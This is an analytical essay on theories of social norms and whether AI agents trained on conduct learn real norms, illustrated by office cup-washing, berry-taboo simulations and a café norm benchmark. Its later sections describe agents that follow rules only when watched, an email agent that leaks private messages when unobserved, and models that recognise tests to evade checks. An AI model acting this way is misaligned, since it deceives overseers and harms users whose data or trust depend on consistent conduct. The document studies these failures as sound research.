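The verdicts also depend on the criteria. The designers wanted a grandparent who gives advice and reminisces, and a parent who sets conditions when a child asks to go out. A character that passes has met those designers' expectations of family life, which other families might not share.

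## What a norm is and what makes conduct appropriate

Designers need a standard to judge how an agent reacts to a broken promise or a dirty cup. If they want to use the group's own standard, they have to know which of its behaviors are norms, and researchers disagree about what a norm is.

### Habits, conventions and norms

A norm is a standard that a group expects its members to keep and enforces with sanctions, which can be as mild as a frown. A convention is a pattern that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left. A habit is something people commonly do, whether or not anyone expects it of them.

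The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates them by asking what people would do if others behaved differently. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), she says that she brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but that she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if her co-workers asked for pay based on seniority. The table shows the same test applied to the office kitchen.

| | Example | If everyone else stopped | If one person breaks it |
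|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | People rinse dust out of a cup before filling it | Most would carry on | Nobody minds |
| Convention | Clean cups go on the left-hand shelf | Most would switch to the new shelf | Someone can't find a cup |
| Norm | People wash the cups they use | Many would stop too | Colleagues disapprove |

A recording of the kitchen might not show whether people were following a custom or a norm. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), Bicchieri notes that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a norm in another, and can change from one to the other over time.

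### Norms as expectations about other people

In Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule applies to a situation and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). She argues that groups need norms where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating.

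Suppose two colleagues share a kitchen. If both wash their cups, each gets 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one washes, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by leaving the cup, whatever the other does. Now suppose a norm makes leaving a cup feel 2 points worse when the other person washes theirs, because of guilt or fear of criticism. Someone who expects the other to wash with probability q gets 2q on average from washing and q·(3 − 2) + (1 − q)·1 = 1 from leaving, so washing is better only if q is above one half.

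In the office, where 30 people in 100 wash their cups, q would be about 0.3, so these two would leave theirs. Bicchieri's account can therefore explain why the sink is full even though 95 people say everyone should wash up. She notes that people's own opinions predict their conduct poorly, and their beliefs about what others approve of predict it better. The office workers may not even know that 95 of them agree. Posting the survey on the fridge would tell them, but they would still see from the full sink that many people don't wash their cups.

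A norm can also shape behaviour without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. Records of their conduct would contain few favours, so an agent trained on them might not learn that the Ik had a norm of returning favours.

Bicchieri thinks that people mostly follow norms automatically rather than calculating in this way, and that they may notice their expectations only when others fail to meet them. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that theories like Bicchieri's still define norms in terms of individual attitudes, although social relationships shape people's choices in the first place.

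### Norms as labels that a group enforces

In the account of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group shares a classification that labels conduct as acceptable or punishable, and its members punish violations even when they are not the victims. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker announced which acts were unlawful, but there were no public enforcers. Citizens had to shun outlaws and were allowed to take their property.

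Most groups decide informally which conduct is acceptable. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) mentions conversations about whether it was all right for a co-worker to leave the milk out. She argues that researchers focus too much on whether people comply and too little on what they punish, because punishment is what sustains the system of norms.

The two accounts disagree about an office where nobody comments on the cups. Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces, so washing up could still be a norm there. For Hadfield and Weingast, the 95 people would share an opinion but lack the enforcement that makes it a working norm.

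### Why groups keep silly rules

Groups also enforce rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as a rule that men must not wear skirts. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules" because they have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, though the people who follow them rarely consider them silly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether a group still enforces its important ones. Suppose someone in an office steals food on one day in 100, and someone hangs a cup the wrong way round on one day in two. Over ten days, a newcomer has about a 10% chance of seeing how colleagues react to a theft and a 99.9% chance of seeing how they react to a badly hung cup. If the same people would object to both, their reaction to the cup is evidence of whether they would enforce the rule against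 theft. The silly rule also has to take little effort to follow. In the researchers' simulation, groups with silly rules of this kind were better at keeping their members when confidence in enforcement was shaken.

Another explanation is that people can't tell which of their inherited rules matter. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes Latin American groups that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks generally know only that adding it is their tradition. An agent that ignored every rule without an obvious purpose would sometimes ignore one that protects people's health.

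### Agents that practised on a harmless taboo

Köster and colleagues also tested whether silly rules give a group practice at enforcement. They put eight learning agents at a time into a small simulated world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

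Agents could also fire a beam at one another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The researchers trained separate populations with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent ate a taboo berry, it changed colour in a way that the others could see but it could not. Any agent that then hit it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Because the target still lost 35, each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, so punishing agents for eating a harmless berry looks wasteful.

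The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, but they did with the useful taboo, because punishment could follow soon after they ate the berry. They learned faster with both taboos, and later in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although there were twice as many to eat. In the middle of training, the groups with both taboos also had the highest total scores, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

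The order in which the agents learned explains this. Until some of them could recognise an offender, chase it and aim, the others had little reason to avoid taboo berries. An agent can use these same skills to enforce any taboo, but it has to learn which berries to avoid one colour at a time. The harmless taboo gave the agents more offenders to practise on. When the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one object, those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

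The 2020 version of the study also found that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with both taboos did. The gain in total score tended to be larger in bigger groups and harder tasks, though it did not rise steadily with either.

The researchers supplied the taboos, the colour change and the reward for punishing, so the simulation doesn't show how a group invents a rule or why anyone enforces it. The advantage in total score had also disappeared by the end of training. As Köster and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not establish that human societies have silly rules for this reason. Later work, such as *Reading the Room* (2026), uses invented rules of this kind to test whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm.

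### Asking what a person like me does

The agents in the berry world began with no knowledge and learned only from points. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from people who already know their culture. The group, which includes Köster, revised the theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026).

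In one theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in a situation like this. The action a is a sample from p(a | c), where c is everything the person has in mind, including relevant memories, and p is a network in the brain, modeled as a large language model.

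In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and would come to mind in many other situations involving apples. If there were a plate instead of a banana, she wouldn't need a memory to keep her from eating it, because the network already contains the knowledge that plates aren't food. The model never assigns a number to how much Alice likes apples.

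The researchers define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. A thought experiment can test for one in the kitchen by replacing a fraction f of someone's memories of colleagues washing cups with memories of colleagues leaving them unwashed. If the person becomes more likely to leave a cup as f rises, precedent is influencing them.

Copying alone does not make a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses female fruit flies that watch another female choose a male of a certain colour and then prefer males of that colour. The preference spreads into a local tradition, but Leibo and colleagues would count it as a norm only if a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supported it. They also require this pattern to extend across a large group of people who are mostly strangers, so an office of 100 is a borderline case.

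They designed the theory to explain five facts about norms.

| Fact | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role are part of c |
| Their content is often arbitrary | Mourners wear black | Any pattern can persist once it has enough precedent |
| People usually follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors | A familiar situation has a short, very likely completion |
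| They can change quickly | Smoking in public became less acceptable | Each person who switches adds precedent for the new pattern |
| Sanctions maintain them | People gossip about offenders | Seeing or hearing about a sanction changes what people do next |

The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't put precisely into words. Traffic laws are explicit, while the right distance to stand from someone in conversation is implicit. An explicit norm affects conduct only when it comes to mind, but with enough repetition it can become part of the network and work without conscious thought. A sign above the office sink might at first affect only the people who notice it, but after some months they might wash their cups without looking at it. When the two kinds conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit norm,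 because it changes through repetition and mostly not through argument.

### The same facts explained by reward

Rational-choice theories explain norms through the rewards people seek. They treat a norm as an equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes as supported by self-fulfilling expectations. For example, two colleagues who share a kitchen have two equilibria once guilt counts among their payoffs, since each does best by washing their cup if the other washes theirs and by leaving it if the other leaves theirs.

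Theories of this kind can account for the same five facts. Norms are arbitrary because a game can have several equilibria, and they change quickly when enough people move from one to another. Norms vary by situation because different situations are different games. Sanctions affect behavior by changing the payoffs, and people act automatically when past rewards have formed a habit.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people. They object that a rational-choice theorist has to supply the payoffs from outside the theory, and that small changes to them can reverse the result. In the kitchen example, if guilt subtracts 0.9 points instead of 2, leaving a cup while the other person washes theirs is worth 2.1 points, more than the 2 from washing, and the norm collapses. Nobody knows how to measure guilt accurately enough to tell which value is right.

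Leibo and colleagues also argue that weighing consequences is itself a norm, which economists and managers learn and enforce. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, by contrast, make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs, and many explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way. Leibo and colleagues consider their theory the simpler one because pattern completion can reproduce both calculation and custom.

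This argument from simplicity is weak. The single mechanism is a network trained on a large record of human culture, which already contains the norms the theory is supposed to explain. The theory is also hard to refute because it can reproduce both calculation and custom. The researchers acknowledge that they have less to say about how culture began. The berry simulation explains this better, since its agents started with no culture and learned to comply because others punished them, but it depended on payoffs the researchers chose.

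The more useful difference between the theories concerns what a sanction does. In a rational-choice theory, it mainly makes the offender worse off, whereas for Leibo and colleagues, it mainly shows everyone what the group considers acceptable. For example, if you remark to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister suffers nothing, but your friend learns something about how a prime minister is expected to behave. Some evidence suggests that both effects matter. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a signal about the norm, and the simulated players in that study weigh both the norm and their own gain.

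### Why anyone ought to follow a norm

Suppose 70 of every 100 people in an office leave their used cups in the sink. A theory in which people act on their predictions of what others do can explain why a newcomer leaves a cup there too, but it doesn't seem to explain why the newcomer ought to wash it. It also seems unable to account for reformers, who break with what people around them do.

On reform, Leibo and colleagues reply that appropriateness is "not an inherently conservative force". Everyone has several identities, and demands for change often appeal to one of them. An office worker who asks what an environmentalist would do may act differently from one who asks what a busy accountant would do. One person sets too little precedent to change a norm, but a group can set enough. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority of about 25% was enough to convert a whole group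 to its convention. The 30 people who wash their cups exceed that share, but the result may not apply to them, because people gain by matching each other's conventions, whereas washing a cup takes a minute of their time.

This is a plausible account of how reform spreads, but it is less helpful for explaining the first person to object, who may have no group to identify with. Bicchieri answers this more directly by distinguishing social norms from moral rules, which people follow regardless of what others do or expect. For example, someone who washes up on principle will keep doing so even when others leave their dishes in the sink.

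Leibo and colleagues have more trouble explaining what people ought to do. They hold that sanctions make norms binding, and that a community's norms also determine what counts as a good reason. This can explain why people feel bound and how they justify themselves, but it can't show that the community's norms are right. They accept that norms can be harmful. By their definition, helping slaves to escape was inappropriate in a society that punished people for it.

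*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes preference-based models for recording what people choose but not why, which makes the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. A record of what people punish has the same weakness unless it includes their reasons.

Hadfield keeps the two questions separate. When an audience member asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, she called this a "should question" that people have to settle through their institutions. Her own work aims to predict what a group will treat as acceptable. The safest reading of all three accounts is that they can help designers find out what a group's norms are, but designers need a separate argument for building an agent that obeys them.

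### What each account implies for training by reward

If Bicchieri is right, records of conduct are not enough to train an agent, because it must also learn what people think others expect. An agent rewarded for every clean cup would learn a habit, since it would keep washing up whatever its colleagues did or thought. If the reward depended on their conduct and expectations, the agent would learn something closer to a human norm, but many designers would prefer the habit for this task because an agent following the norm would stop washing up when its colleagues stopped.

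Hadfield and Weingast's account suggests training on people's reactions. Hadfield gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room and knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A person paid by the box would walk round the vase, because they can imagine what their employer and community would think. An agent that learned to predict such disapproval could treat it as a penalty, even if its designers had not anticipated the vase. It would need to keep observing people, since their reactions change. If it learned only to avoid disapproval, it might behave differently when nobody could see it.

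Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as information about what is appropriate, and reducing it to a reward discards much of that information. In the 2024 version of their theory, they discuss a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It is hard to write a reward that covers every such case, but designers can tell a language model to act as a human janitor would, because it has already learned many norms from human writing.

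They argued then that the most powerful AI systems had learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. Developers now train leading models on reward as well, which makes the argument less reassuring. Training on reward changes the network's weights, which is where implicit norms are stored according to the theory. It can therefore establish a norm more firmly than an instruction can, but it can also weaken one. A robot rewarded only for clearing rooms quickly might gradually stop being as careful with phones as the janitor is.

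Norms learned from text can also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses agents that learn norms from children's stories before training on reward, and warns that even ten-year-old stories may teach parenting norms that people have since abandoned. Written rules have a similar problem, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that training a model's judgment should, in principle, cope better with change. An agent with good judgment might notice that the office had bought a dishwasher and that colleagues had started complaining about cups left to dry by the sink.

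## How copying conduct differs from following a norm

Suppose two people in an office wash every cup they use, but one would stop if nobody else were around. A record of what they do while colleagues are present would not distinguish them. Psychologists and philosophers have described how two such people differ in several ways, and their accounts support an argument that training an agent on conduct cannot guarantee that it learns a norm.

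### Compliance, identification and internalisation

In the 1950s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways in which people come to accept influence from others. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) summarises them.

| Process | Why the person goes along | When the behaviour appears | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain reward or approval, or avoid punishment or disapproval | When the other party can observe it | Washes up if the manager might see |
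| Identification | To keep up a relationship or role that is part of their self-image | When that relationship or role is on their mind | Washes up when thinking of themselves as one of the team |
| Internalisation | Because the behaviour fits their own values | Whenever those values are relevant | Washes up whenever a dirty cup would burden someone |

In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman played recorded interviews about school segregation to Black first-year college students. Some heard a powerful speaker, who controlled things they wanted, some an attractive speaker, with whom they would like to be associated, and some a credible one. The students then gave their views on three questionnaires. The powerful speaker's influence depended on whether the speaker would see the answers. The attractive speaker's influence depended only on whether the students had the speaker in mind, and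 the credible speaker's depended on neither.

Kelman separated the three processes by changing the conditions afterwards, so he did not need to ask the students about their motives. The same approach could work for agents. However, the experiment measured opinions after a single recording, so it is weaker evidence about conduct that people learn over years.

Kelman notes that people who have internalised a standard, holding it as part of their own values, also judge for themselves whether a demand is valid, so their conformity is more conditional. For example, someone who washes up out of concern for colleagues would leave a cup in the sink if one of them fainted and needed help.

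### Accepting a rule as a standard

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted two points of view on a rule. An observer with the "extreme" external point of view ignores people's attitudes and records only how often they conform and what sanctions follow when they don't. People take the internal point of view when they accept the rule as a standard for everyone in the group, including themselves.

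Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that people who accept a rule intend to conform to it and criticise those who don't. They don't object when others make the same criticism, and they use words such as "ought" and "wrong". A mere habit involves none of these attitudes or practices.

Hart also thought that a group has a social rule only if most of its members conform to it. By this test, the office has no rule about washing up, since most people leave their cups in the sink.

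Hart was arguing against theories that explain law through sanctions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes offered one such theory, suggesting that we look at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. An agent that has learned only to avoid penalties resembles the bad man. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers building AI agents that instead take the internal point of view, which would obey the law even without sanctions and might respect its purpose as well as its wording. Kolt calls this "a tall order", partly because agents tend to game whatever measure designers use.

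Acceptance in Hart's sense differs from internalisation, because Hart allowed people to accept a rule for any reason, including long-term self-interest. Shapiro gives the example of judges who apply the law to collect their pay. Such a judge might stop applying it when the pay stops. Hart's account is most useful for describing how people respond to each other's conduct, which Kelman's three processes leave out.

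### Many rules fit the same behaviour

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more basic problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains with a series of numbers. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 may be following the rule "add 2", which gives 12 next, but other rules produce the same five numbers and then continue differently.

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a famous puzzle in 1982. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called "quus":

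x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that the person must have meant quus by "plus" all along, and so should have answered 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to find a fact about the person that refutes it. Their past answers don't refute it, and if they say that they learned a general instruction, such as to count the two groups together, the sceptic can give "count" a strange interpretation too.

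Kripke's solution, which he drew from Wittgenstein, relies on other people. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can assess and correct what one does. That may be true of a program running alone, but it is less clear for an agent whose colleagues correct it, for example by complaining when it leaves a cup.

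Kripke asked what makes an answer correct, given what the person meant. Designers can set that part of his puzzle aside, because they mainly want to know what an agent will do in situations that were not in its training. That question has an answer even if Kripke's sceptic is right about meaning. But designers still face the other part of the puzzle, which is that many rules fit the same finite record.

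### The argument about training

In the kitchen, the counterpart of quus is the rule "wash when watched". If someone was present every time the agent used a cup in training, the argument is as follows:

1. The agent's conduct in training fits the norm "wash your cup", but it also fits rival rules such as "wash when watched".
2. Training selects only on that conduct.
3. So training alone does not settle which rule the agent has learned.

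Probability theory gives the same result. To update the odds between two rules, we multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities that the rules assign to the evidence. Both rules predict a clean cup whenever someone is watching, so the ratio is 1, and even ten thousand clean cups seen this way leave the odds unchanged.

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) make the stronger argument that training by reward can favour the rival rule. Their example is an email agent negotiating a deal that must not reveal private messages. Suppose revealing one is the only way to close the deal. If the training system would notice, an agent that always keeps the secret behaves the same as one that keeps it only when watched. If the system would not notice, the second agent reveals the message, closes the deal and earns more reward.

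Training can also favour a kitchen agent that washes its cup only on days when the training system checks. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for the minute it saves by leaving a cup, and loses 3 points if the system detects it. Over 1,000 training days, the system fails to check on 100. An agent that always washes up scores 0, while one that can tell which days are unchecked leaves its cup on those days and scores 100.

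If the agent can't tell whether it is being checked, the average penalty for leaving a cup is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and the gain is 1, so it does best by always washing up. The result therefore depends on whether the agent can detect the checks. If leaving a cup gained 5 points, the agent would do better to leave it and take the penalty, even if it were always checked. Baum and colleagues describe a norm learned in this way as a price, which an agent can choose to pay.

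They do not claim that every trained model learns the rival rule, and their claim about penalties does not apply to behavioural cloning, which uses none. Cloning still has the same gap in its evidence, because records of the kitchen cannot show what people do when nobody is recording.

### How well the premises hold up

Both premises are true of the simplest kind of training, but designers can weaken each of them.

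A preference for simple rules may help to select the norm. "Wash your cup" is simpler than "wash your cup when watched", since it needs no information about who is in the room. If each extra yes-or-no detail in a rule halved its initial probability, a rival with ten extra details would start about 1,000 times less likely than the norm. Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to the sceptic because it can help us choose between two hypotheses but can't explain what makes either true. Designers who only want to predict an agent's behaviour can still use simplicity.

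A network may learn a different rule from the one a person would infer. Addition is a simple rule, but Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found that models trained to add were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had seen, while their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six methods from earlier research that were meant to help extended the range, but none removed the collapse. A language model may also easily learn the rule "wash when watched", since people have written a great deal about behaving better around others.

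Varied training data can exclude some rival rules outright. Designers could check the cups secretly, so that an agent following "wash when watched" would sometimes get caught. Secret checks can also test a trained agent. If an agent left 5% of its cups unwashed when it thought it was alone, 60 secret checks would all find clean cups only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). An agent that passes may still be following "wash unless you are certain that nobody will ever check", and designers can't exclude every rule of this kind.

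This matters less if the remaining rival rules differ from the norm only in situations that hardly ever arise. A shopkeeper who would get only sums in the trillions wrong can still be trusted to give customers the right change. But Baum and colleagues point out that agents in use mostly act where no training system is scoring them, so they are usually in untested situations.

The second premise, that training selects only on conduct, seems weaker if designers also train the agent on reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small language model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. They wanted it to learn the general rule, but on other subjects it used a box only 10.3% of the time. Adding a sentence to each training answer saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box raised this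 to 94.5%.

The added sentence states the rule but gives no reason for it. When the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant sentence saying the question was one of a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers on other subjects, and they could not explain why. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with what the sentence means. In related tests, a model trained on answers that explained why animal welfare matters showed more concern for animals than one trained on answers that gave ordinary practical reasons.

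These experiments show that two sets of training examples with the same final answers can teach different rules. The argument still partly applies to them, because writing a reason is also behaviour. As Baum and colleagues observe, an agent can learn to write whatever reasoning earns reward. The kitchen agent might write "I always wash my cup" whenever someone is likely to read it.

The argument therefore shows that training does not guarantee that agents will learn norms, but it does not show that they are unlikely to. Children also learn from a finite number of examples and corrections, and most grow up to keep many norms when nobody is looking. They have some advantages, such as being similar in nature to the people they learn from. Barman and colleagues add that a community keeps correcting its members, whereas a test compares a model with a fixed set of past judgments.

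### If an agent would act rightly in every case

If an agent would wash its cup whenever the norm required it, even when it was alone, in a hurry or safe from any penalty, it is hard to see what "real" internalisation would add. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) defends a similar view. The philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens should act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading, Rawls worried that people who comply for strategic reasons would stop when it suited them, so what matters is a commitment that holds across circumstances, whatever the person feels. They add that, as Kant observed, people can't be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's.

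One of Kripke's objections to explaining rules by what people are disposed to do concerns mistakes. A person who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 = 28. If their rule is whatever they are disposed to do, 28 is correct by their rule, although we want to call it a mistake. Similarly, a colleague who tends to forget her cup on Fridays is breaking a norm, not following a rule that exempts Fridays.

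The reply can account for much of this if it includes more of what the person would do. If someone points out the cup, the forgetful colleague apologises and washes it, while someone who really followed the Friday rule would be puzzled by the complaint. Kelman similarly predicted that people whose lapses harm others would feel mainly fear if they merely comply, guilt if they identify with a role, and regret if they have internalised the standard.

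Kripke also objected that a disposition concerns what someone would do, whereas a rule concerns what they should do. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it matters less here because the group's norm already settles what the agent should do. The agent's dispositions only have to match that norm.

Suppose a spy lives abroad for 20 years and keeps every local custom perfectly, even alone at home, in case somebody has hidden a microphone. The spy would abandon the customs if headquarters gave the order, so the spy would not act rightly in every case. Now suppose headquarters has closed and the spy would ignore any new order, keeps the customs without fear of discovery, and teaches them to the neighbours' children. The spy then differs from a local person only in history, and it seems pointless to insist that the customs are fake.

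A polite visitor takes off their shoes in a host's house, even when the host is out, but wears shoes at home. The visitor has internalised the wider norm of respecting other people's houses and follows it without fear or pretence, but does not think that people in general should take off their shoes. Good conduct in private therefore does not show exactly which norm a person holds. An agent that worked in several offices might do better by respecting each office's rules than by having a fixed commitment to the rules of one.

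The last person washes every cup because they fear a manager who they believe sees everything. They might stop if they lost this belief, or ignore a guest's cup if the manager didn't care about it. But if the fear could never fade and covered everything the norm covers, we could not distinguish this person from a willing colleague by any test of conduct. We would still pity them and perhaps give them less credit, but those judgments are about their life and character and would not help us predict whether they will wash the cups.

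The reply is a convincing account of what designers need, but nobody can test an agent in every case. The agent's reasons still matter because they are evidence about the cases that designers haven't tried. If an agent washes up because it expects to be seen, designers can predict that it will stop when it doesn't expect to be seen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest two ways to get more evidence from machines than we can get from people. Researchers can run the same system through many simulated situations, varying whether a principle serves its interests, and they can examine its internal workings to see whether the principle affects its decisions.

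### Signs that an agent is following a norm

The three accounts and the invented cases suggest several things to look for. Each has other possible explanations.

| What changes | What a norm-follower would do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | Still wash its cup | It suspects a hidden check, or has a fixed habit |
| Sanctions stop | Keep washing up | It hasn't noticed yet |
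| Washing up becomes costly | Wash up when busy, though perhaps not in an emergency | It expects a penalty greater than the cost |
| A new case arises | Wash a borrowed bowl too | Its training included something similar |
| The norm changes | Use the new dishwasher, as colleagues now expect | It copies whatever others do |
| Someone else breaks the norm | Remind them, or accept that others may | Training rewarded it for complaining |
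| Colleagues have irrelevant habits | Ignore the colleague who taps each cup twice | It never noticed the tapping |

The signs are more informative together because the alternative explanations tend to fail different tests. An agent with a fixed habit washes up in private, but keeps washing by hand after the dishwasher arrives. An agent that copies the majority switches to the dishwasher, but leaves its cup when the others leave theirs. An agent that fears penalties may wash up even when it has to give up a lot to do so, but stop when it is sure it is alone.

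Designers also have to decide what counts as a change in the norm. Colleagues who have stopped complaining about dirty cups because they are busy may still expect clean ones, so the agent should keep washing them. If they have stopped because they no longer care, an agent that keeps washing the cups is acting out of habit, although a person who had internalised a wider value, such as not making work for others, might also continue.

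Baum and colleagues argue that no behavioural test can show that a model complies when unobserved, because the test is itself an observation and the model may recognise it. This is right if "show" means "prove". Compliance recorded by a hidden camera is still good evidence about a simple robot that cannot detect the camera, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that is good at recognising tests.

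### What children copy

Research on children bears on the last sign in the table. Children who watch an adult complete a task often copy steps that do nothing to help, which psychologists call over-imitation. *Reading the Room* cites research in which Ben Kenward and colleagues concluded that these children are more likely to be learning a norm than misjudging what the extra steps cause. When children can't see the purpose of an adult's action, they may reasonably suspect that people are supposed to do it that way.

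Children also copy selectively. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, which *Reading the Room* also cites, preschool children copied unnecessary actions less when doing so had a material cost.

Copying a colleague can be sensible even when the conduct probably isn't a norm. Suppose a newcomer to an office sees a colleague tap each cup twice before washing it, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the office expects everyone to do this. If breaking the norm would bring a penalty of 10 points in disapproval, not tapping has an expected penalty of 2 points. Tapping is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 2 points, but not if it does more harm than that, such as chipping the cup.

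Children who copy less when copying is inconvenient do not necessarily understand norms, because a child who cared only about their own convenience would do the same. A better test would be to make a norm and an irrelevant habit equally inconvenient to follow, and see whether the child gives up the habit first. The language models in *Reading the Room* were less selective than the children, and kept copying irrelevant habits even when the researchers penalised them for it.

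## Whether agents learn norms or copy habits

A newcomer to a group sees many regular behaviours and has to work out which ones the group would punish it for skipping. Researchers call this ability normative competence. They often test it with invented silly rules, because a language model could follow a familiar norm from memory without learning anything from the group.

### A newcomer in a simulated café

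In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play a newcomer in a simulated café, represented as a small grid. The newcomer has a two-part task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine other characters, controlled by simple programs, do their own tasks. The café also has a hidden norm, chosen from a list of 50.

The newcomer can break the norm, but doing so loses it 20 points, as much as it can earn from the whole task, and marks it for one step with a red X visible to everyone. Other characters get the same mark when they break the norm. The researchers include at least one character who doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can learn from that character's mistakes.

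The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze that statement and run six tests, three in the same café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both parts of the task without breaking the norm.

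The table shows how often the three strongest models succeeded in the café.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Coordination | The queue bends one step to the left | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
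| Allocation | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

These models could do the tasks themselves, reaching between 86% and 96% of their goals. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. What the models learned in the café mostly carried over to other buildings, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded 51.3% of the time.

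Four small open-weight models succeeded in at most 3.3% of the café tests. Li and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026, so their results may understate what current models can do.

People's score of 88.0% counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tests, not to measure how well people usually do. If all the norms were equally hard and people succeeded independently, at least one person in a group of four would succeed 88% of the time even if each person succeeded only 41% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The score therefore doesn't show that a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

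### Agents that learned to stand still

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learned only from points. Each agent practised with a single norm for a million steps. When the agents earned points only for the task, they reached at least 98% of their goals in the café but broke the norm in 91% to 93% of tests.

Adding penalties for violations and collisions raised success to only 8% for one network design and 13% for the other. With these penalties, the agents reached only 11% and 16% of their goals, respectively. They waited on about 55% of steps and never moved in about a fifth of the tests.

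An agent that stands still breaks no norms, so the researchers count a success only when the newcomer also completes its task.

### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

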